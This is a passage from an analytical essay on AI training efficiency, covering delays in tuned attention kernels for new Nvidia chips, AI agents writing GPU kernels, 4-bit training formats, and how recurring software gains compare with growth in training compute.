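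(70/0.85 + 25/0.35) / (70/0.85 + 25/0.75) ≈ 1.33

If the chips also spend 30% of their time communicating or waiting, the gain falls to about 1.21. That is still large for one kernel, but far less than 2.9.

In Dao's measurements of complete training runs, faster attention sped up training more when the inputs were longer. FlashAttention-2 roughly doubled the speed of attention on the A100 compared with the original FlashAttention. It made training a model of 1.3 billion parameters 29% faster with inputs of 8,000 tokens and 4% faster with inputs of 2,000.

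Links between chips tend to improve more slowly than arithmetic speed, and kernel libraries can't do much about them. This is one reason the reset could be larger for a big cluster than for a single chip. Slow links may help explain why Beam's newer chips did little more useful work than Llama 3's, although Beam's sparse design probably contributed too.

### How soon gains flatten on one chip

If the chip stays the same, the first kernel that uses it properly brings the largest gain, and later kernels add little. The most recent improvement is a kernel from Meta and Colfax Research. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) compares it with FlashAttention-4 on the same B200, six months after the FlashAttention-4 paper.

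| Chip | Change in software | Speed of attention relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | First FlashAttention to FlashAttention-2 | About 2 |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-3 | 1.5–2.0 (forward pass) |
| H200 | Better ordering of the work | 1.04–1.14 |
| B200 | cuDNN 9.13 to FlashAttention-4 | 1.1–1.3 (forward pass) |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 to the kernel of Stashuk and colleagues | 1.07 on average |

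The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100. Its gain came from starting the longest pieces of work first, so that all processors finish at about the same time. FlashAttention-4 (Zadouri et al.) used this method on a newer chip and also tested it on the H200. Work on a new chip can therefore speed up an old one, though the gain in this case was small.

The 7.3% gain that Stashuk and colleagues report is an average over 24 cases. Causal attention, in which each token relates only to those before it, matters most here because language models use it. For causal attention, the gain was only 3.1%, and the forward pass was 1.5% slower. The kernel is also less accurate. In the worst case, the relative error in one of the gradients was about six times that of FlashAttention-4, although both passed the same accuracy test.

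The forward pass without causal masking has almost no room left for improvement. A hardware profile showed the matrix units busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would make the kernel only about 3.7% faster. Its best speed, 1,787 trillion operations per second, is 79% of the official peak, which suggests it could run 1.26 times as fast. Most of the difference between these estimates probably comes from the lower clock speed under heavy load, though they aren't exactly comparable because the profile and the speed test used different power limits. Software had achieved nearly all the possible speedup for this kernel about two years after Nvidia described the Blackwell design.

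These results cover a single operation. Whole training jobs may keep improving for longer, since engineers can work on communication and scheduling once the kernels are fast.

Hardware changes can also ease a bottleneck that engineers have worked hard to reduce in software. Nvidia's B300, an update of the B200, computes exponentials twice as fast. Stashuk and colleagues estimate that exponentials then take only half as long as matrix multiplication, so there is less to gain from speeding them up in software. Some of the work on FlashAttention-4 therefore became less valuable within the same hardware generation.

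### How long tuned code takes to arrive

The FlashAttention papers date Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, to 2020. They date Nvidia's description of the H100 to 2022 and its description of Blackwell to 2024. Because the papers give only years, the delays can only be stated as ranges.

| Chip | First described | Tuned code | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | FlashAttention-2, July 2023 | 2.5–3.5 |
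| H100 | 2022 | FlashAttention-3, July 2024 | 1.5–2.5 |
| B200 | 2024 | FlashAttention-4, code in about mid-2025 | 0.5–1.5 |
| B200 | 2024 | FlashAttention-4, paper in March 2026 | 1–2 |

The date for the code comes from the blog post, which puts the first release eight months earlier. This dating relies on the post and the paper having come out together. The delays seem to be getting shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. The delays also overstate how long customers waited, because Nvidia describes a chip before shipping it in volume. The first delay isn't really the time it took to adapt code to the A100, because most of Dao's improvements would have helped on older chips too.

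Still, each version arrived late in its chip's time as Nvidia's leading accelerator. Dao published his A100 kernel when the H100 was already out, and tested it on both. FlashAttention-3 followed in the year Nvidia described Blackwell. Hari and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, write that new generations bring important features every year or two, and that without AI help many developers may not finish tuning for one before the next appears. They offer this as motivation rather than measurement, but it fits the history of FlashAttention.

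In his July 2023 paper, Dao also expected the H100's new instructions to give a further 1.5–2x speedup, but left that to future work. A year later, FlashAttention-3 achieved a 1.5–2.0x speedup in the forward pass. The size of the opportunity was already known, so the delay was due to the engineering.

The gain from removing such a delay depends on how fast the chip runs at launch. Suppose that an operator uses a chip for four years, and that attention runs at 35% of peak for the first year and a half and 75% after that. The average is 60%, so having the tuned code from the first day would let the chip do 25% more attention computation over the four years. If the vendor's library instead reached 60% of peak at launch, the gain would be only 8%.

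Fleets also contain several kinds of chip. Meta, for example, runs its ads models on Nvidia, AMD and its own accelerators. If the newest chips supply a third of a fleet's output, doubling their speed raises the total by only a third. But the older chips stay in service, so code optimized for them late can still improve performance for years. An agent that can tune code with little expert effort would be useful on those chips too, because experts have usually moved on to the newest ones.

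### Can agents shorten the wait?

Language models learn to program from existing code, and little exists for a new chip. A similar shortage of examples probably held GPT-5.5 back on Alibaba's benchmark. Hari and colleagues also warn that models may lag behind the latest programming tools.

Documentation can make up for some of the missing examples. In the KernelCraft benchmark, agents write low-level kernels for accelerators with unfamiliar instructions. Each agent gets the chip's documentation, a compiler, a simulator and a correctness check, and it repairs its program over many rounds. *Contour* (2026) reports that leading agents can sometimes write correct kernels with competitive speed. That result is modest, but the agents work under the conditions engineers face before a new chip ships, when they may have only a manual and a simulator. *Contour* also describes a system that builds up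 its own examples as it works. One agent compares slow and fast versions of a kernel and writes down the lessons, which another agent uses to plan further changes.

Another remedy is to give the agent a simpler language. Hari and colleagues designed one in which the agent makes only the choices that matter most for speed, such as block sizes and number formats, and a compiler handles the rest. Its grammar is about 170 lines long, so a model can learn it from the prompt. On 59 KernelBench problems on the H100, the small model GPT-5-mini wrote code that ran at 0.40 times the speed of PyTorch with Nvidia's ordinary tools and 1.27 times in the new language. When the model was also given estimates of how far each kernel was from the hardware limit, its code ran at 1.56 times the speed of PyTorch. PyTorch is a weak baseline, but that doesn't affect the comparison between Nvidia's tools and the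 new language.

The model could do this without having seen the language before, which is encouraging for work on new chips. However, the compiler relies on CUTLASS, a mature Nvidia library that already supports the H100. For a new chip, somebody has to extend the library first.

*Ave* (Mai, Guo et al., 2026) provides the best evidence from non-Nvidia chips. On AMD's MI300X, existing agent systems using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote matrix-multiplication kernels that were 1.8 to 14.3 times slower than AMD's own library. Ave lets the agent label the numbers in a kernel and state rules about them, for instance that two numbers may be multiplied only if they come from matching positions. The compiler checks the rules and, if one fails, reports the thread and data element involved, whereas a normal test would show only that the final answer is wrong. With Ave, the same model wrote kernels that reached 89–99%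 of the throughput of the best hand-tuned libraries on matrix multiplication, attention and mixture-of-experts layers.

Agents that come this close could replace a lot of expert work on a chip without good libraries. But AMD's experts had already written such libraries for the MI300X, and Ave chooses its optimizations from a curated knowledge base. Mai and colleagues say that discovering new algorithmic optimizations is outside Ave's scope. So Ave might have ported a known design to the B200, but it probably would not have invented FlashAttention-4's workaround for the slow exponential unit.

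Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks, three of which run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The median speedups mix these tasks with the Nvidia ones, so they aren't much evidence about Ascend.

Some tuning needs no knowledge of the chip. CompileIQ, which Nvidia released with version 13.3 of its CUDA programming tools, runs an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, but over the compiler's internal settings instead of the kernel's code. According to an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's page, it produced gains of up to 15% on Meta's kernels. The search needs only a kernel and a way to time it, so it should work as soon as a chip and its compiler are available. But it can't change the kernel's design, and old code is slow mainly because its design doesn't use the chip's new features.

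Better tools help human engineers as well. FlashAttention-4's forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for FlashAttention-3's, because Zadouri and colleagues wrote it in a Python-based language instead of C++. An agent that tests hundreds of versions of a kernel would save hours of compiling.

None of these results compares agents with experts on a chip that is new to both. Amazon's CompoundingKernel comes closest. One of its agents rewrote an attention kernel for the B200's newest matrix instructions and made it much faster, but FlashAttention-4's code had been public for over a year by then.

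Agents seem most likely to shorten delays like the one before FlashAttention-3, when experts already knew what they wanted to build and roughly how large the gain would be. The agents that Li and colleagues tested wrote much faster kernels once they had an expert's design. FlashAttention-4 needed new ideas as well as new code, and there is much less evidence that agents can speed up that kind of work.

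## How much more speed can lower-precision number formats give?

In a detailed test published in 2026, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic made training 1.5 to 2 times as fast, on a chip whose peak speed is four times as high in 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit models usually learned slightly less from the same text, which cancels part of the gain. Chip makers can halve the number of bits only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1 bit, and each halving speeds up the whole job by less than the one before.

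### What the bits do

A computer stores a floating-point number in three parts. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give a fraction that places the number between that power and the next:

value = ± 2^exponent × (1 + fraction)

More exponent bits widen the range of sizes that a format covers, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighboring numbers.

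| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP8 (the E4M3 version) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

Apart from its sign, an FP4 number has only eight possible values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

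Lower-precision numbers are faster partly because the wires that feed a chip's matrix units carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, so numbers half as wide arrive twice as fast. Multiplying them also takes smaller circuits, so a chip can fit more circuits. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the GB200's matrix speed as twice the 16-bit (BF16) rate at 8 bits and four times at 4 bits. On the GB300, the 4-bit rate is six times the BF16 rate, so it is only a rule of thumb that halving the width doubles the speed.

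Memory traffic also shrinks, though by slightly less than the fourfold cut from 16 bits to 4. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, adds an 8-bit scale to every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits, 3.6 times less than in BF16. This speeds up decode, which spends much of its time loading weights. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the finished model DeepSeek-R1 to NVFP4 kept its benchmark scores within about 1% of the FP8 version. But results vary by task. In one comparison in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 4-bit version of a model matched the 16-bit one on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified (52.2%) but fell from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

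### From 32 bits to 8

Training is harder to do in low precision than serving because it has to preserve very small gradients and updates. FP16 covers such a narrow range that gradients often overflow or round to zero. The usual remedy, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is to multiply the loss by a factor such as 1,024 before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. BF16 has the same range as FP32, so it doesn't need this scaling.

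A different problem with BF16 is that it can round away small weight updates. Its numbers just above 1 are 0.008 apart, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again. After a thousand such updates, the weight should be 2 but would still be 1. Training software therefore adds the updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

For 8 bits, engineers also had to scale numbers in blocks. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used one scale for each 128 × 128 block of weights and one for each group of 128 activations (the numbers passed between layers). An unusually large number then reduces precision only within its own block. Nvidia's FP8 runs follow a similar recipe and keep the first block of layers and the last two in BF16. DeepSeek's run reached 35% of its chips' 16-bit peak, so it made little use of the extra speed FP8 offered in theory.

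### Getting 4 bits to work

Even small blocks lose information in a 4-bit format. If the largest number in an NVFP4 block is 12, a scale of 2 maps it to 6, the largest FP4 value. The block can hold only 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and their negatives, so a value of 0.4 rounds to 0.

Nvidia's recipe reduces the damage from outliers with a Hadamard transform, which replaces the numbers in a block with scaled sums and differences of those numbers. For example, a block of one 12 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers that are each 3 or −3, which suit the format much better. The recipe applies the same transform to both inputs of a multiplication, so it cancels out when the arithmetic is exact. Nvidia uses the transform only when calculating how the weights should change.

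Rounding can also introduce bias. If the chip rounds 0.4 down to 0 every time, the errors all go in the same direction and can accumulate over a long training run. Stochastic rounding turns 0.4 into 1 40% of the time and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.4. Nvidia uses it only for gradients and uses ordinary rounding for everything else, because the added randomness makes individual errors larger.

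The backward pass also reads weight matrices along columns instead of rows. If each group of 16 numbers in a row or column had its own scale, the forward and backward passes would use slightly different versions of the same weights. Nvidia avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale.

Even with these techniques, training diverged when every linear layer ran in 4 bits. Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of the layers, mostly near the end of the network, in higher precision. Attention and normalization also stay in 16 or 32 bits. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) supports keeping the final layers in higher precision. Its improved recipe ended with a loss 0.59% above BF16. The gap rose to 0.91% without higher precision in the last four layers. Removing only stochastic rounding or only the Hadamard transform raised it less.

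### How much quality 4-bit training loses

In its first long test of the 4-bit recipe, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tasks, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7%, below the FP8 model's 59.5%.

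In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) improved the recipe with more accurate scales and a better way of removing bias from the gradients. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended 4-bit arithmetic to attention and the optimizer, on a smaller model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measured speed as well as loss.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Excess loss at the end |
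|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, about 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87–6.53%, depending on the recipe |

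The 4-bit penalty seems to shrink as models grow. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it was under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fitted loss against training compute for small sparse models and found that the penalty fell as compute increased but didn't disappear.

Nvidia now uses 4-bit arithmetic to train its large open models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained that model in NVFP4 from start to finish, after finding that a late switch to 8 bits improved the loss but not the benchmark scores. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia switched copies of the run to BF16 after 5 and 10 trillion tokens. After another 74 billion tokens, their loss was about 0.3% lower than the 4-bit run's. This probably understates the full penalty, since a late switch can't undo all the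 effects of the earlier 4-bit training. The main run later became unstable, and switching it to BF16 didn't fix the problem, so low precision may not have been the cause.

### What a worse loss costs in compute

A developer can make up for a higher loss with more training, and scaling laws for precision try to estimate how much more compute that takes. Quartet, an earlier 4-bit recipe that Agrusa and colleagues built on, treats rounding errors in the forward pass as equivalent to having fewer parameters, and bias in the backward pass as equivalent to having less data. For example, if a format's errors made parameters 80% as effective, a 10-billion-parameter model would perform like one with 8 billion.

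One of Nvidia's experiments gives a rough price. MXFP4, an older 4-bit format, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales, so it fits the numbers less closely than NVFP4. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens ended about 2.5% above the BF16 loss in MXFP4 and 1.5% above it in NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to catch up with NVFP4. If every percentage point costs about the same, then

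extra training factor ≈ 1.36^(loss gap in percentage points)

Closing a gap of 0.6% would require 1.2 times as much training, and closing a gap of 1.2% would require about 1.45 times as much. These are rough estimates because the multiplier varies with model size and the amount of text.

Robert Hu's *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* reports both training speed and loss on held-out text for a Llama-style model trained on GB200s with several recipes, so the gain in speed can be compared with the reduction in model quality.

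| Recipe | Speed relative to BF16 | Training loss relative to BF16 | Loss on separate text relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, Nvidia's library | 1.47 | +1.34% | +0.42% |
| The same, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | +0.87% | +0.30% |
| MXFP4, custom kernels, Hadamard transform | 1.98 | +2.11% | −0.31% |
| MXFP4, custom kernels, no Hadamard transform | 2.01 | +6.53% | +6.70% |

By Nvidia's figure for how much extra training offsets a higher loss, making up for a training loss 2.11% higher would take 1.9 times as much training, which would cancel nearly all of the 1.98-fold speedup. But on separate text, the same model did slightly better than the BF16 one, so none of the speedup would be lost. Hu ran each recipe only once, and the training-loss figures come from single batches near the end of each run. The net gain from this recipe could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing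 to a factor of 2. The fastest recipe is easier to judge because its loss was far worse on both measures.

The speedup also depends heavily on the software. Before each 4-bit multiplication, the chip has to find the largest number in every block, calculate the scales, round the numbers and pack them. If separate kernels do this, the extra memory traffic can cancel out the time saved by faster arithmetic. Hu fused these steps, using generative AI tools to help develop the code, and the custom MXFP4 recipe ran 35% faster than Nvidia's library. Some of that advantage came from the simpler format and a different batch setup. When both used NVFP4's scaling method, the advantage was 18%.

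### Recipes are harder to test than kernels

An agent can time a kernel in seconds, but the quality of a 4-bit training recipe may become clear only after weeks of training. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that recipes that ended up worse often looked better at first. With every layer in 4 bits, their 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. At the speed Hu measured with Nvidia's library on a model of similar size, training on 300 billion tokens would take about 3,000 GPU-hours.

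Small tests can be misleading about which number format will work best in a full training run. On saved data from one training step, Hu found that a custom version of NVFP4 had smaller errors than MXFP4 in all 288 comparisons. But when Hu used it for the corresponding part of a full run, the training loss ended 2% higher than with MXFP4 alone. An automated search that relied on the small test would have chosen the worse recipe.

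Many studies of 4-bit training measure only accuracy. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), for instance, emulates a new 4-bit format on Huawei chips that calculate in BF16, so it can't show how much the format would speed up training.

### Why utilization falls when a job gets faster

Suppose a training step takes 100 seconds at 40% utilization, and matrix multiplication takes 60 of those seconds. A new format doubles the speed of matrix multiplication, so the step takes 70 seconds, and the job runs 100/70 = 1.43 times as fast. But the chip's peak has doubled as well:

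new utilization = 40% × 1.43 / 2 ≈ 29%

The simple bound on further speedup, 1/u, rises from 2.5 to 3.5, though engineers haven't made the job less efficient. Part of the increase comes only from dividing by the new format's higher peak speed when calculating u. Suppose a quarter of the useful operations are in attention, which stays in the old format. A perfect chip would then need 10 seconds for attention and 15 for the rest, instead of 20 for everything. The job takes 70 seconds, so the true bound is 70/25 = 2.8.

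Hu's measurements show the same effect. The BF16 run used 43.6% of the GB200's 16-bit peak. The custom MXFP4 recipe with the Hadamard transform did almost twice as much useful work per second. That is 86.3% of the 16-bit peak but only 21.6% of the 4-bit peak, because the 4-bit peak is four times as high.

### Is a 4-bit operation worth as much as a 16-bit one?

Training compute is a count of operations, and a 4-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one. A developer who moves from BF16 to a 4-bit recipe that is twice as fast therefore doubles training compute per chip without new hardware. But each operation may contribute slightly less to the model's quality, which would lower algorithmic efficiency.

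Using Nvidia's figure for how much extra training makes up for a given loss gap, a 4-bit run with a gap of 0.6% has an algorithmic efficiency of about 1/1.2 = 0.83. A format that doubles speed with the same loss gap would raise effective compute by a factor of 1.66.

Peak speed and utilization must also refer to the same format. Hu's fast MXFP4 run performed about 2,160 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU, which is 86.3% of the BF16 peak of 2,500 trillion or 21.6% of the 4-bit peak of 10,000 trillion. Multiplying the 4-bit peak by the BF16 utilization would give 8,630 trillion, about four times the actual speed, and could make a change of format look like a large jump in effective compute.

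### How many halvings remain?

Four-bit formats can be halved to two bits and then to one. The next table extends the example above, in which matrix multiplication takes 60% of a 16-bit job's running time, under the assumption that each halving doubles the speed of matrix multiplication and changes nothing else.

| Bits | Speed of the whole job | Gain from the latest halving | Utilization against the new peak |
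|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 40% |
| 8 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 1.16 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.09 | 6% |

Real gains will differ. Keeping 15% of the matrix work in 16 bits would reduce the speedup at 4 bits from 1.82× to 1.62×. Better kernels for the rest of the job can increase the speedup, which is how Hu's custom recipes could reach about 2×.

Moving from 4 bits to 2 would bring at most a 1.16-fold gain in this example, so it would be worthwhile only if it required less than 16% more training. Based on Nvidia's estimate of how much extra training offsets a given rise in loss, the loss could rise by no more than about half a percentage point. The choice between two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, made a difference of a full point. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, and the 4-bit recipes already depend on higher precision in some layers,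 so 2-bit pretraining seems unlikely to be worthwhile with current methods. Memory savings would also be limited, because the scales don't get smaller. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, a 2-bit format would take 2.5 bits per number, a 1.8-fold reduction from NVFP4.

Chip makers can still make 4-bit arithmetic faster without using fewer bits, as the GB300 shows. But this barely speeds up the whole job once matrix multiplication takes up only a small part of the step.

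### Dettmers and Fu on what is left

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, helped develop widely used methods for shrinking models to 4 bits. In his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from "one-off features that exhaust quickly," including 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, matrix units and faster memory. He expects any further change of format to trade memory against computing speed. He also thinks improvements to whole racks and data centers might run out in 2026 or 2027.

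Dan Fu, whose figures on low utilization are cited earlier, replied a week after the essay appeared. According to Together AI's summary, he argues that FP4 training and better joint design of software and hardware could improve performance by another order of magnitude. He adds that current models are a lagging indicator because developers trained them on older chips and smaller clusters.

The evidence on number formats mostly supports Dettmers. Three halvings have taken training from 32 bits to 4, and the remaining two seem likely to add little speed. But the gains from 4 bits have not run out quickly. Nvidia described its Blackwell chips in 2024, and Hu was still finding double-digit improvements in 4-bit training speed in September 2026. Dettmers's forecast for racks and data centers looks too early, since Beam's pretraining in 2026 reached only 21% of its chips' peak 16-bit speed.

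Fu was right that FP4 training would become practical and that better kernels would matter, but a tenfold speedup is much harder to support. To run ten times as fast as Hu's BF16 run on the same GPUs, a job would need roughly the GB200's entire 4-bit peak, even though attention doesn't run in 4 bits. Beam started from lower utilization, so a tenfold gain would require about half of its chips' 4-bit peak, assuming that peak is also four times the 16-bit peak. Hu reached 22% of the 4-bit peak with a small dense model on 32 GPUs, which is far easier to run efficiently than a large sparse model on thousands. A tenfold gain would probably have to include newer chips and larger clusters, which Fu also expects.

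Fu and Dettmers disagree less about AI agents. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that agents had become useful even for writing GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss," and Dettmers urged people to use agents so that they aren't left behind.

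## Do recurring efficiency gains make effective compute grow faster?

Recurring efficiency gains usually don't make effective compute grow faster. If agents tune the code for each new chip sooner than people would, they raise effective compute by about the same percentage in every chip generation, so its growth rate stays the same. Growth speeds up only if utilization would otherwise have kept falling from one generation to the next. Even large gains are small compared with the growth of training compute. Doubling a job's utilization raises effective compute by as much as about five months of that growth, at the average pace since 2020.

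### How fast is training compute growing?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI used the same figure in September 2025.

An average over six years can hide a recent slowdown, though. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. After sixteen more months of fivefold yearly growth, the largest run would be about 4 × 10^27. Someone may have trained such a model in private, since there is little data on closed models after early 2025. But Epoch AI also notes in its essay on software progress that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

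Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute did. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Leading labs can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If the two largest labs started with 20% of the total and quadrupled their computing power each year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

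Longer training runs have also added to compute growth, but they too have a limit. Training time for frontier models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027 and argues that longer runs would make little economic sense. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth of 5 times a year would drop to about 3.6 times (5 / 1.4).

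Larger clusters also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. It thought labs might keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. The long-run rate of 5-fold a year is therefore probably too high for the next few years, and the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales is a reasonable estimate if growth slows.

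### How much time is a gain worth?

Because growth compounds, we can convert a speedup into time with logarithms:

years of growth = ln(speedup) / ln(yearly growth factor)

A 1% cut in training time lets the same cluster do 1/0.99 = 1.0101 times as much training. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gain equals ln(1.0101) / ln(5) = 0.0062 years of growth, or 2.3 days.

The table does the same for three gains: the 1% that Novikov and colleagues report for Gemini, GPT-6 Astra's median speedup of 1.33× over official recipes, and the doubling of speed that Klarna reported for one of its own models. The last column gives the number of successive 1% cuts that would match a full year of growth.

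| What is growing | Growth per year | 1% cut in time | 1.33-fold speedup | Doubling | 1% cuts to match a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 2.3 days | 2.1 months | 5.2 months | 160 |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5 | 4.0 days | 3.7 months | 9.1 months | 91 |
| Peak computing per dollar | 1.49 | 9.2 days | 8.6 months | 21 months | 40 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, older estimate | 2.8 | 3.6 days | 3.3 months | 8.1 months | 102 |
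| Algorithmic efficiency, newer guess | 10 | 1.6 days | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 229 |

No developer could make 160 such cuts on today's runs. A job at 40% utilization would reach 100% after 91 cuts, which would put it 6.8 months ahead at the long-run growth rate. Beam's pretraining run, at 21% utilization, would gain 11.6 months if systems engineers could remove every inefficiency. They could not gain more without also moving the arithmetic to a faster number format.

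### Growth in computing per dollar

A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more peak performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. Epoch AI calculated this from the sales and prices of 24 chips, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The value of a software gain therefore depends heavily on its timing. A 1.33-fold speedup was worth almost five years of better chip prices at the 6% pace, but less than five months once performance per dollar was doubling every year.

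Epoch AI bases its trend on the speeds in each chip's specification sheet and warns that real performance per dollar can be quite different. If code runs poorly on a new chip at first, buyers get less than the 49% gain until engineers have tuned the code. Agents that tune code quickly would deliver that gain sooner.

### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain by at least severalfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study to estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of around 10. It calls this method "quite unreliable."

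GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude across sources.

Part of the measured progress may also come from training larger models, because the same algorithms bring larger efficiency gains at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of network, with 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. For models trained with about 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress could amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold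 gain from Moore's law over the same period.

This leaves the comparison between software gains and compute growth about the same. It could make a faster kernel look more valuable, because the kernel lets the lab train at a larger scale, but buying more chips has the same effect.

Training compute is also the most important measure for the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that scaling explained 77% of top models' performance at the start of its sample and 88% at the end. Their training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over that time, far more than the estimated gains from better algorithms.

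### A model of repeated resets

New chips restore some room for efficiency gains, so comparing the gains with one year's growth isn't enough. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what happens when the gains recur.

Suppose a new chip arrives every two years with 2.5 times the peak speed of the last one, which is close to what Nvidia has achieved. The 16-bit peak speeds listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) rise by a factor of 3.2 from the A100 to the H100 and 2.3 from the H100 to the B200. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study of 32-bit speeds, found slower growth, about 1.8 times every two years.

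Each chip starts at 35% utilization because the old code suits it badly. Engineers raise utilization in a straight line to 70% over 18 months, and it stays there for the remaining six. These figures resemble the history of FlashAttention on the H100. Average utilization over the two years is

(18 × 52.5% + 6 × 70%) / 24 ≈ 57%

where 52.5% is the average during the climb. If agents finish the same work in one month, the average becomes

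(1 × 52.5% + 23 × 70%) / 24 ≈ 69%

The next table shows the average useful speed of one chip, as a multiple of the first chip's peak speed, for a developer that always uses the newest chip and keeps the number of chips, running time and algorithms the same.

| Generation | Peak speed | Useful speed, 18-month climb | Useful speed, 1-month climb | Advantage of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 22% |
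| 2 | 2.5 | 1.42 | 1.73 | 22% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.55 | 4.33 | 22% |
| 4 | 15.6 | 8.89 | 10.82 | 22% |

Agents have new work to do in every generation, and each time they prevent the same loss. Useful speed still grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation in both columns. If the developer withdrew the agents, the 22% gain would disappear with the next chip, so maintaining this level effect requires continual work.

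Switching to automation would look like faster growth at first. If a developer relied on people for the first chip and agents for the second, useful speed would roughly triple, from 0.57 to 1.73. With the next generation, the increase would return to 2.5 times. The 22% gain equals about a month and a half of growth in frontier training compute.

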